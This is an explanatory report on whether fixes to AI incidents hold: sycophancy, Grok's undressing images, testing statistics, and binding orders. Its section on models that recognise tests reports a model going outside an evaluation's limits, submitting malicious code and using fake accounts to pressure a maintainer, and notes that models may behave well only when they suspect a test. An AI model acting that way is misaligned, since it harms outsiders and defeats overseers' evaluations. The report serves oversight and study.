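Suppose instead that the plaintiff is alive and still uses ChatGPT. On Friday 25 April 2025, Ravi, a subscriber, asks it about his plan to sell novelty umbrellas. The updated model calls the plan brilliant and urges him to act that day, so he spends $8,000 on umbrellas he cannot return. On Saturday he sues OpenAI in federal court for his $8,000 and an injunction to stop the company from offering him a model that encourages reckless decisions. OpenAI rolls back the update on Monday and asks the judge to dismiss the case.

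OpenAI would bear the burden of proof only if Ravi sued that weekend. Hardly anyone harmed by the update could have found a lawyer and filed in time, so in practice the quick rollback would have protected OpenAI from the doctrine almost completely.

Even on Saturday, OpenAI could argue that Ravi lacks standing because he can protect himself by not using ChatGPT. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, describes a federal ruling that people suing over Google's Gemini could not seek an injunction, partly because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". Ravi could reply that OpenAI had not announced the update, so he had no reason to avoid it.

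Someone harmed by another person's use of ChatGPT would have a better answer. The woman who sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's harassment alleges that he used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She could not have protected herself by changing her own settings.

If Ravi has standing, the rollback cannot moot his claim for $8,000. It can affect only the injunction, for which the judge must first decide what conduct has to stop. OpenAI would say that Ravi's complaint is about the version it released on 25 April, which it had withdrawn by 29 April. Ravi would say that it is about advice that flatters people into harmful decisions, whichever version gives it. His description fits his injury better, since he would have lost the same money if an older version had praised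 the umbrellas. But a judge will not forbid a chatbot to be encouraging, so Ravi would need evidence that the restored version also flatters people into harmful decisions.

The judge would then look at OpenAI's promises about future models, which were less firm and narrower than Nike's promise not to sue. OpenAI wrote that it would "commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", but it set no limit on how sycophantic a model could be and remained free to change its process.

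That makes OpenAI's position closer to the government's in *Fikre*. OpenAI described its current plans but didn't rule out another sycophantic model, just as the government's promise didn't rule out listing Fikre again. OpenAI's case was stronger in one respect because it explained how the problem arose, whereas the government never said why it had listed Fikre.

OpenAI could have made a promise like Nike's about the April version alone. OpenAI fully controls whether that version is used and has little reason to bring it back. A promise that no future model will flatter users is much harder to keep, because nobody at OpenAI chose the flattery in April. The company could still promise to run a particular test on every new model and withhold any that score badly.

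OpenAI would do well on the factors from *Sheely*. The fault was unintentional, the company began to correct it within three days of finishing the release, and it publicly admitted a mistake, though not legal liability. Ravi would point to the reason for the mistake, which is that OpenAI released the update because users liked it. In August, the company restored GPT-4o for much the same reason. OpenAI has put its customers' preferences ahead of its testers' doubts and then ahead of its own plans, and it may do something similar again.

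Each side should probably win part of the argument. If Ravi asked only for an order against the April version, OpenAI could make that request moot by firmly promising never to offer that version again. If he asked for an order covering later models, OpenAI's posts would probably not meet the "formidable burden". Ravi would still have to prove that he needed an injunction, and the judge might refuse one if the restored model gave him sensible advice.

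The date of the ruling could change the result. If OpenAI had asked for dismissal on 8 August 2025, it could truthfully have told the judge that GPT-4o was no longer in ChatGPT, but it restored the model within days. By March 2026 it could make the same argument with better evidence, because it had moved almost all its users to newer models before the second removal. Ravi could still reply that OpenAI was running GPT-4o for other companies and could put it back in ChatGPT.

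### Whether the incident is closed

An incident reviewer can consider evidence that would not matter to Ravi's case, including how later models behave towards other users. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its GPT-5 system card, the safety report it released with the new model in August 2025. On the company's sycophancy test, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In a preliminary check of real ChatGPT answers, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

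These numbers are the best evidence that OpenAI learned from the incident. It had promised to start measuring sycophancy, and within four months it had done so and published an improvement. But the comparison used a post-rollback version of GPT-4o, which scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as the main GPT-5 model. The rollback had therefore left a good deal of sycophancy in place, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users only days after publishing the comparison. The system card gives no score for the April update, so it does not show how much the rollback helped.

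OpenAI also designed and ran the test itself. Researchers outside the company have found sycophancy across the industry. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments where participants discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot, they rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

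The experiments help explain why a developer may have trouble keeping such a fix in place. Dana's company gains nothing when its chatbot recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, but a company whose chatbot flatters people may gain loyal customers and may lose some when the flattery stops. OpenAI saw this in August 2025, when subscribers asked for GPT-4o back. People can want a warm chatbot without wanting a sycophantic one, but a company that trains on user ratings may find it hard to increase warmth without also increasing sycophancy.

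The case for closing the incident is strongest if the record covers only the update of 25 April. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, published a probable cause and changed the checks that had missed the problem. There is no sign that the company offered that version again. A reviewer could reasonably close that record, noting that the company has not confirmed the cause.

A record about sycophancy in ChatGPT should stay open because the 33 coordinated suits and the states' claims are unresolved, and OpenAI has made no binding promise about its next model. The GPT-5 scores are also more than a year old, and OpenAI has since adjusted its models' personality in response to people who missed GPT-4o. Before closing the record, a reviewer should ask OpenAI how its current models score on the same test.

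## Testing whether the harm has stopped

Outsiders have better evidence about xAI's limits on Grok's image editor than about OpenAI's rollback. xAI and X, the social network under the same ownership, restricted the editor several times in January 2026. Journalists and a Dutch foundation then tested the editor, and in March a judge in Amsterdam had to decide whether the restrictions worked.

### What Grok produced in eleven days

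According to the Amsterdam District Court (2026), Elon Musk announced on or around 29 December 2025 that X users could have Grok edit images other people had posted. Users soon had it digitally undress women and children without their consent.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated how often this happened from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of all the images were sexualised. CCDH also estimated that 23,338 images appeared to show children, which implies about 101 in the sample.

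Chance alone could have moved the total by only about 30,000 either way, because the sample was so large. The estimate for children is less certain, since a count of 101 could easily have been 20 per cent higher or lower.

The definition of a sexualised image affects the count more than chance does. The New York Times (2026), using a cautious method, found that sexualised images of women probably appeared in 1.8 million posts or more, which was 41 per cent of the total. CCDH also counted men and children, and it covered 11 days rather than the newspaper's nine. Neither total is the number of people Grok undressed without consent, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. A reviewer testing whether a fix worked should use the same definition before and after the fix.

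CCDH's total works out at about 273,000 sexualised images a day. If users had kept asking for them as often, a fix that stopped 99.9 per cent would still have let through about 270 a day.

### The January restrictions and the first tests

The companies made four changes in January. The dates below are those the Amsterdam court used, and two of them differ by a day in the *Doe v. X.AI* complaint.

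| Date in 2026 | What the companies said they changed | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger safeguards against sexualised images of minors, including filters that reject some requests | Grok's feature on X and the chatbot at grok.com |
| 9 January | Only paying users could make images | The Grok account on X |
| 14 January | Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account on X |
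| 20 January | Further limits on images of real people in revealing clothing | Grok on X and the chatbot at grok.com, worldwide |

Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could use it and made them easier to identify, but it didn't change what Grok would do for subscribers. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, says users began asking Grok for abusive images of her around 11 January, two days after the limit took effect. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the restriction of 14 January applied to subscribers too, which made it stronger.

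In tests published on 16 January, Guardian reporters used Grok to turn photographs of real, fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping down to bikinis. They could also post such material on X, where anyone with an account could see it within seconds. About a week later, Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still digitally undressed people.

These tests are good evidence that the restriction of 14 January left gaps. The Guardian's results can't show whether the restriction of 20 January worked, because the newspaper published them four days earlier. A company can fairly object to a test that is older than its latest fix, and a reviewer should then ask for a new test.

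Asato alleges that one video, made from a television interview she gave, showed a group of men assaulting her and included details that no user had requested, such as men pulling up her clothing. A filter that reads only the user's request can't catch details the user didn't ask for. Testers therefore also need to examine the images Grok makes, in addition to counting the requests it refuses.

### The Amsterdam judgment

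Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February demanding that they stop Grok from making two kinds of image. One was undressed images of real people who had not consented, and the other was child sexual abuse material. It got no reply at first and served a summons on 24 February. In March the companies' lawyers replied that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed either kind. (The judgment dates this letter to 6 March in one passage and 9 March in another.)

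The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests showed that Grok could still produce such images, and the companies' lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Later that day Offlimits tested Grok again. It used a photograph of a real person to obtain a video that placed the person in a sexualised context, and Grok did not check whether the person had consented. Offlimits sent the companies examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

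Judge E.A. Messer ruled for Offlimits on 26 March because the companies had not shown that their measures worked and the video gave reasonable grounds to doubt that they did. The judge considered it significant that Offlimits could make the video on the same day the companies denied that this was possible.

The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits submitted images of a fictional girl who it said looked about 14. One was plainly sexualised but showed no explicit nudity. The judge did not decide whether that image was illegal. Users could push the limits of what Grok would make, and the judge found this enough to leave the effectiveness of those safeguards in doubt as well.

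xAI also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. At the hearing it said it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them.

The court forbade xAI to generate or distribute undressed images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material there. It forbade X's Irish company to offer Grok on the platform while Grok breaks either ban. The order against X Corp., the US company, covers only the undressed images. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that the court lacked jurisdiction over harm from images of fictitious people outside the Netherlands.

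Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it disobeys, up to €10 million. A company would reach that limit after 100 days of disobedience.

The order protects only people who live in the Netherlands, but its effect may be wider. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that xAI has to stop offering the function everywhere because Grok can't identify where the person in a photograph lives. That seems right in practice, unless xAI finds a way to recognise Dutch residents.

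### How the ruling differs from the US doctrine

The Amsterdam case was a *kort geding*, a fast Dutch procedure for urgent requests, and the ruling is provisional. The judge applied European data protection law and Dutch rules on wrongful conduct, not the US voluntary cessation doctrine, and the ruling doesn't bind any US court. xAI may have appealed, though there seem to be no public reports of it. The judge made the order enforceable immediately, so an appeal would not by itself have suspended it.

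Offlimits would have found it harder to sue in a US federal court. xAI made its last reported change on 20 January, five weeks before the summons, so Offlimits would have had to prove a continuing threat before xAI had to prove anything. A federal judge would also have asked which particular people were in danger, whereas Dutch law let Offlimits sue in the public interest without naming anyone it represents.

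The judge nevertheless treated the evidence much as a US court does when a defendant claims to have stopped. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, emphasises that the companies failed to show that their measures worked. Offlimits had also tested the product and given the judge the results, which the plaintiff in *Jones v. Moscot.com* had not done.

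The ruling can't show what Grok does now. In July 2026, Asato asked a British court to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*. xAI had not yet filed a defence. By December the Offlimits test was nine months old, and xAI could have repaired Grok or made it worse in that time. Anyone deciding today whether to close the incident would have to test Grok again.

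### Why repeating the same requests proved little

The companies told the judge that they had repeated the requests Offlimits used on 9 March and that Grok's feature on X had refused them. The judge held, with little explanation, that this did not remove the doubt. Several good reasons support that conclusion.

One explanation for the conflicting results is that the companies checked a narrower set of products. They reported refusals from the feature on X, while Offlimits had said that both free and paid Grok accounts still produced illegal images. The judge had also noticed that the January safeguards apparently did not cover the separate Grok app. If the app can still be used to undress people in photographs, refusals on X don't help them, because users can make an image in the app and post it elsewhere.

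The companies had also wanted the exact prompts so that they could investigate and, if necessary, add new measures. Sharing the prompts would help engineers repair the product, but it would make those prompts a poor test of the repair, because the engineers could block them and leave similar requests working. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but a refusal would look the same if it had. Grok can also give different answers to the same request even if xAI changes nothing, so one refusal doesn't show that a request that worked before has stopped working.

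Dana's company should still repeat her employer's original question, because a dangerous answer would prove the patch had failed. A better test uses new questions, written by someone who hasn't seen how the patch was made.

The companies also told the judge that they had not tested image requests mentioning ages under 18, because the law forbids it. A developer shouldn't have to commit a crime to test its product, but the judge pointed out that the companies could hardly be certain that such requests never worked without trying any. A partial answer may be to test the request filter with the image generator disconnected, so that a failure produces no picture. A developer's lawyers would have to check that even this is legal, and the test wouldn't show what the generator adds to images that the user didn't request.

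### "Impossible" and "no 100 per cent guarantee"

The companies said their safeguards made it impossible to generate child sexual abuse material with Grok, but in the same proceedings they said a 100 per cent guarantee of compliance was technically impossible. The judge found these positions inconsistent.

The second statement was more accurate, since nobody can test every request Grok might receive. xAI weakened its case by claiming more than its evidence could support. It would have been more credible if it had told the judge how many requests it tried on each product, how many failed and what it did about the failures.

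That kind of honesty would still have hurt xAI, because the order allows no failures. The judge reasoned that the companies would owe nothing if, as they claimed, the images were impossible to make. That gives little reassurance to a company that expects even one failure a day. xAI's safest course would be to stop Grok from editing photographs of people altogether, which is easier to check than a filter meant to separate harmless edits from harmful ones.

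How much testing is enough depends on how bad one failure would be. When the failures are sexual images of children, no failure rate is acceptable. When they are only mildly embarrassing, it is more reasonable to object that extensive testing hinders harmless uses, such as removing a stranger from the background of a holiday photo.

### What a clean test run can rule out

If testers send a repaired system 3,000 randomly chosen requests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests.

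Let p be the share of requests on which the system fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that would still produce no failures at least 5 per cent of the time, the testers set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the answer is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

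With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If users send a million such requests a day, the system could still fail 1,000 times a day.

| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

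The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. For an engineer's 500 clean tests of Dana's chatbot, the bound is 0.6 per cent, which would allow up to 600 dangerous answers among 100,000 cleaners.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the requests people really send and that each test adds new information. Testers often break the second assumption without noticing. If they ask each of 30 questions 100 times, they have 3,000 answers but have tried only 30 wordings. They have learned a lot about those wordings, but for wordings in general they have closer to 30 tests, which gives a bound of about 10 per cent.

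A person or another model must also detect the failures. If the checker misses half of the bad answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. A reviewer should ask how the company graded the answers and whether a person looked at a sample of them.

The count of clean tests restarts after any update that could affect the behaviour. Suppose the 2,000th test produces a dangerous answer, the company patches the chatbot again, and the next 1,000 tests are clean. The company can't claim 2,999 clean tests, because the first 1,999 were of the earlier version. It has 1,000 clean tests of the new version, which give a bound of 0.3 per cent.

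### Users who try again

The 3/n rule assumes that requests arrive at random. This is roughly true when cleaners ask about bleach, because they have no reason to keep rewording a question once they get a safe answer.

If Grok refuses, people who want an image of a stranger undressed change the wording, try another photograph or move to the app. Suppose that each new attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the highest rate consistent with 3,000 clean tests. A user who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of getting an image, and one who makes 700 has about an even chance. If 1,000 such users make 50 attempts each, about 50 of them will succeed.

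Those 50 can then tell everyone else what worked. Anyone who copies a successful request may succeed far more often than one time in a thousand, perhaps almost every time. Requests to the Grok account on X are usually public posts, so a successful wording can spread without anyone sharing it on purpose. The failure rate can therefore rise after the tests end, even though xAI has changed nothing.

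For this kind of harm, the testers should include people trying to defeat the safeguard. They should have time to learn from each refusal and should use every product that ordinary users can reach. Their results won't fit the 3/n formula, because each attempt depends on the last. A reviewer can instead record how many hours skilled testers took to defeat the safeguard, or that they never did. Offlimits apparently needed no such effort, since it told the companies that illegal images were still easy to make.

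### Models that recognise a test

The tested model may also behave better because it notices the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. AISI then replayed the incident with simulated tools and wrote 100 similar scenarios. In those scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 per cent of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent,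 and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, never did (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its written reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to its models' improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but AISI could not tell how much of it came from the models recognising the test.

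If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, 30,000 clean runs would lower the 3/n bound for tests but provide little evidence about ordinary use. The problem is probably smaller for Dana's chatbot, since a question about cleaning a bathroom looks the same whether a tester or a cleaner sends it. It is greater for agents that work for hours in an artificial setting, where they have many chances to notice something odd.

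### Counting failures in real use

A company can avoid part of this problem by sampling what its product does for real users after the fix. CCDH's method would work for this too. Another 20,000 of the images that Grok posts on X could be classified in the same way as the first sample. If the share of sexualised images fell from 65 per cent to 2 per cent, the restrictions probably had a large effect, though someone would still have to check whether the remaining 400 images showed real people.

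Such a sample includes images made by the users who adapt, but it still can't prove that the harm has stopped. If none of the 20,000 images broke the rules, the 3/n bound would be 0.015 per cent. At the rate of the first 11 days, up to 690 of 4.6 million images could still be forbidden.

Outsiders can sample only what people post publicly. If someone uses the Grok app to digitally undress a colleague and sends the picture to friends, nothing appears on X for CCDH to count. xAI can see more of what its own products generate, so it is best placed to run this check. An outside auditor could confirm the results under rules that protect users' privacy.

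Bad publicity may also drive abusive users away for a few weeks, which would lower the count even if Grok had not improved. To allow for that, xAI could report how many requests for undressed images it received and how many succeeded. Dana's company could do the same by searching its logs for questions about mixing cleaning products and having a chemist check the answers. If it found 6,000 such questions in the month after the patch and the chemist found no dangerous answers, the bound on the rate of dangerous answers would be 0.05 per cent, based on questions that cleaners really asked.

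## Making a reversible fix binding

A fix that passes every test today is worth less if the developer can remove it tomorrow. A developer can make a binding agreement to keep the fix, or a legislature can require it. Clearview AI agreed to a consent order and Anthropic to a stipulated order, which is much the same thing. In both, the parties agree on terms and a judge signs them, so that the court can punish a breach. A Minnesota law led xAI to switch off part of Grok in that state.

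### What Clearview promised and what a court later required

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites and turns each face into a faceprint, a set of measurements that software can match against other pictures. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to notify people and get their written consent before it collects their faceprints. In January 2020, David Mutnick sued Clearview under that law in federal court in Chicago, and in April he asked for a preliminary injunction.

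Clearview replied on 6 May with a list of changes in Clearview AI's *Clearview Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion* (2020):

- It was cancelling the account of every customer, anywhere, that was not a police force or other government body.
- It was also cancelling every account based in Illinois.
- It had blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois. It would make no new faceprints from such photographs, or from websites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their addresses.
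- It was setting up a way for people to opt out.

Clearview argued that these steps made Mutnick's request moot. But it promised to keep them in place only "until the relevant legal issues are resolved", and it denied that the Illinois law applied to it. If Clearview had won that argument, its promise would have expired and the law would no longer have restrained it. Nike's covenant, by contrast, was irrevocable.

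Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman later denied the injunction. According to Law Street Media's *Consumers Denied Preliminary Injunction in Clearview AI Privacy Litigation*, she noted Clearview's changes and held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a final judgment could not remedy. They had pointed to two data breaches and to subsidiaries in Panama and Singapore, where Clearview might move the data out of their reach, but she found these fears too speculative. The changes therefore helped Clearview avoid an injunction, and it remained under no court order to keep them.

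The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and several other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois state court on 28 May 2020, three weeks after Clearview filed its brief. The court refused to dismiss the suit in August 2021, and on 11 May 2022 it signed a consent order that ended the case.

| | What Clearview promised in May 2020 | What the order required in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Private customers | To cancel all their accounts, nationwide | No access to the database for most businesses and other private entities, nationwide |
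| Customers in Illinois, including police | To cancel their accounts | No sales of access for five years |
| People in Illinois | A way to opt out | A way to block their facial data |
| How long it lasts | Until the legal issues are resolved | Permanently for private customers, and until May 2027 for Illinois customers |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody, because no court had ordered it | The court, if the groups that sued complain of a breach |

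The order mostly required Clearview to do what it had already said it was doing. It was slightly weaker than Clearview's promise on one point, since it covers "most" private customers and the promise covered all. The groups gained time and a means of enforcement, but gave up their request that the court make Clearview delete every faceprint it had taken from people in Illinois without consent. According to the ACLU's summary of the settlement, people in Illinois have to ask if they want their data blocked.

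The parties also chose a term that outsiders can check. An auditor can read Clearview's customer list to see whether it has sold access to a supermarket. An order to exclude every photograph of an Illinois resident would have led to repeated disputes about the ones Clearview missed. Clearview had told the federal court that no technology could find them all, because people upload pictures from anywhere and many pictures carry no location data.

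A reviewer who relies on the order should write down when each part ends. The order's ban on Clearview selling to the Chicago police ends in May 2027 unless someone obtains an extension.

### The order to keep Claude's guardrails

Clearview's order ended a case, but parties can also make a fix binding while the rest of their lawsuit continues. Eight music publishers, including Concord and several Universal companies, sued Anthropic in October 2023. They alleged that it had trained its Claude models on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced the lyrics for users. They asked for a preliminary injunction to make Anthropic keep its guardrails against reproducing lyrics and stop it from training future models on unauthorised copies.

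In a Tennessee court brief, Anthropic (2024) argued that the publishers' request about Claude's answers was moot. The court never ruled on the argument, because it found it lacked jurisdiction over Anthropic and transferred the case to California. At a hearing there in November 2024, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended an agreement about the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024). The parties signed one on 30 December, and the judge made it an order on 2 January 2025.

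Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain the guardrails in its current models and products, and to apply guardrails "in a manner consistent with" them to the text input and output of any new language model or product. The duty is limited to text, so a product that sang the lyrics aloud might fall outside it. OpenAI's posts about sycophancy contained no such enforceable commitment.

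Anthropic may expand, improve or otherwise change the guardrails as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" how well they work. For example, it could, without asking anyone's permission, replace a line-matching filter with a model trained to refuse.

At any time during the case, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are failing for any song they own or control, not just the 500 listed in their complaint. Anthropic must then investigate promptly and send a detailed written reply, saying either when and how it will deal with the problem or that it does not intend to. Whatever the reply, the publishers can ask the judge to step in quickly. The order gives her authority to enforce it "by all lawful and appropriate means".

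Even if Anthropic keeps its promise to leave the guardrails on, a new model could get past them without anyone at the company noticing. A duty to investigate and respond gives the publishers a remedy for that kind of failure, which the promise alone would not.

The order doesn't describe the guardrails or say how often they worked in January 2025. If the publishers claimed that a later version worked less well, both sides would first have to argue about how well the old one had worked. Judges hesitate to punish a party for breaking an unclear order, so that uncertainty would help Anthropic. The parties could have avoided it by attaching test results, such as the share of 1,000 requests for lyrics that Claude refused. The order also sets no deadline in days for Anthropic's reply and no end date for the guardrails, though it probably lasts only until the case ends because it settles part of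 a request for a preliminary injunction.

After signing, the judge denied the publishers' request about the existing guardrails as moot. The guardrails had not changed, but Anthropic could no longer drop them at will.

The agreement left the dispute about training open, and Anthropic admitted no fault. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to forbid training on the lyrics. MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025) reports that she found the publishers had not shown likely irreparable harm and faulted the "undefined nature of the relief sought". Anthropic had argued that lyrics appear all over the internet and would be hard to keep out of its training data, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel titled its discussion of the ruling *Injunctive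 Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. That may be too pessimistic about claims over a model's answers, since the publishers had obtained enforceable terms on those by asking for measures that were already in place.

In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers. The two sides argued the motion in October, but she had not ruled by 24 October, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she was frustrated at not getting clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. Any permanent order would have to define those categories. A federal judge has also dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than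 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Minnesota's ban on AI nudification

A statute can bind a company without its agreement. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification" with only one legislator voting against the bill, and the law took effect on 1 August. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a tool nudifies a picture if it shows an intimate body part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and does so realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belonged to that person. Companies that let people use such a tool face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court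 Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

xAI's own rules already prohibited users from nudifying real people. Once the state law took effect, xAI went further. It says it disabled the capability for users in Minnesota and added restrictions specific to the state, as Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports. It also said that its moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than 10 per cent.

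The threat of a fine may have achieved what xAI's published rules had not. xAI would answer that the law forbids more than the company's rules do. It says the law also covers otherwise lawful pictures, such as a satirical image of a shirtless politician or an image whose subject consented. The state replies that the law exempts satire nobody would believe, and that people can still make such pictures with ordinary editing software. The 10 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the extra requests were abusive, so it can't settle the argument.

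xAI sued the state's attorney general on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the right to free speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, first on 31 July and again, after fuller argument, on 4 September. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his view that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional, and called those questions "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

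xAI's changes to Grok also counted against it. By September it had already modified the product in Minnesota, which made it harder to argue that it needed urgent protection from the law. Clearview's changes had a similar effect on the other side's request. In both cases, the judge saw less need for an emergency order because the company had already acted.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold while xAI appeals the September ruling, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it gives little indication of who will win. During the hold, the law doesn't prevent xAI from restoring what it disabled. Checking whether it has done so would require testing Grok from inside the state.

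The restrictions also depended on where the user was, so someone in Wisconsin could still have asked Grok to undress a woman from Minneapolis without triggering the Minnesota restrictions. The Amsterdam order, by contrast, protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is.

### Comparing the instruments

The table compares the ways of making a fix last, with an example of each.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts | Does it cover later models? | How it changes |
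|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise (OpenAI's posts about sycophancy) | Usually nobody, though a regulator may act if the promise misled customers | Until the company changes its mind | Only if the company says so | The company publishes a new policy |
| Covenant (Nike's promise not to sue) | The people it protects | As long as it says; Nike's is irrevocable | Only if it is written to cover them | Those people agree to a change |
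| Stipulated order (Anthropic's guardrails) | The publishers, through the judge | Probably until the case ends | Yes, for text | Anthropic may change the guardrails if they work as well; other changes need the judge |
| Consent order (Clearview) | The groups that sued, through the court | Permanent in part, five years in part | In practice yes, since it restricts access to the database whichever software searches it | A party asks the court |
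| Statute (Minnesota's ban) | The attorney general; victims can sue for damages | Until the legislature repeals it or a court blocks it | Yes, for every company's models | The legislature amends it |

If Dana settled with her company by private contract and the federal judge dismissed her case, she might have to file a new suit to enforce it. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Insurance* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court does not automatically keep the power to enforce a settlement after dismissing the case. The judge has to put the terms in the dismissal order or expressly keep that power. A company could therefore announce a "binding settlement" that its opponent would struggle to enforce.

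With a court order, Dana could go back to the judge who signed it if the company broke it. The judge could hold the company in contempt for disobeying and fine it until it complied. US judges usually choose the penalty after a breach, whereas the Dutch judge set xAI's daily penalty in advance. A penalty set in advance is better for someone like Dana, who may not be able to afford to argue in court again over the amount.

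Orders between two parties protect few people. An independent songwriter can't use the publishers' procedure if Claude reproduces her lyrics, even though the same guardrail may have failed. Minnesota's law would protect far more people, but a single appeal suspended it for all of them. Clearview had also argued that Illinois could not regulate what it did in New York. By agreeing to the consent order, Clearview removed the risk that the groups who sued would lose on that argument.

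The best instrument for an incident reviewer depends on what threatens the fix. If the company profits from the harmful feature, as Clearview did from private customers, a permanent order matters a great deal. If the main danger is a future model that nobody has tested, Anthropic's terms are more useful than a permanent ban on one old version. None of these instruments makes a weak fix work. If a court orders a company to keep a filter that misses half of the dangerous answers, people can continue to get hurt even though the company complies.

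### Whether binding terms freeze a safeguard

A developer can object that an order makes it keep today's safeguard when it should be looking for a better one. Suppose a judge ordered Dana's company to keep a filter that blocks any answer containing both "bleach" and "ammonia". A year later the company might have a model that recognises dangerous mixtures by brand name and in Portuguese, and can warn people not to combine them. The old filter would block the warning, but the company would have to keep the filter or spend months asking the judge for permission to remove it.

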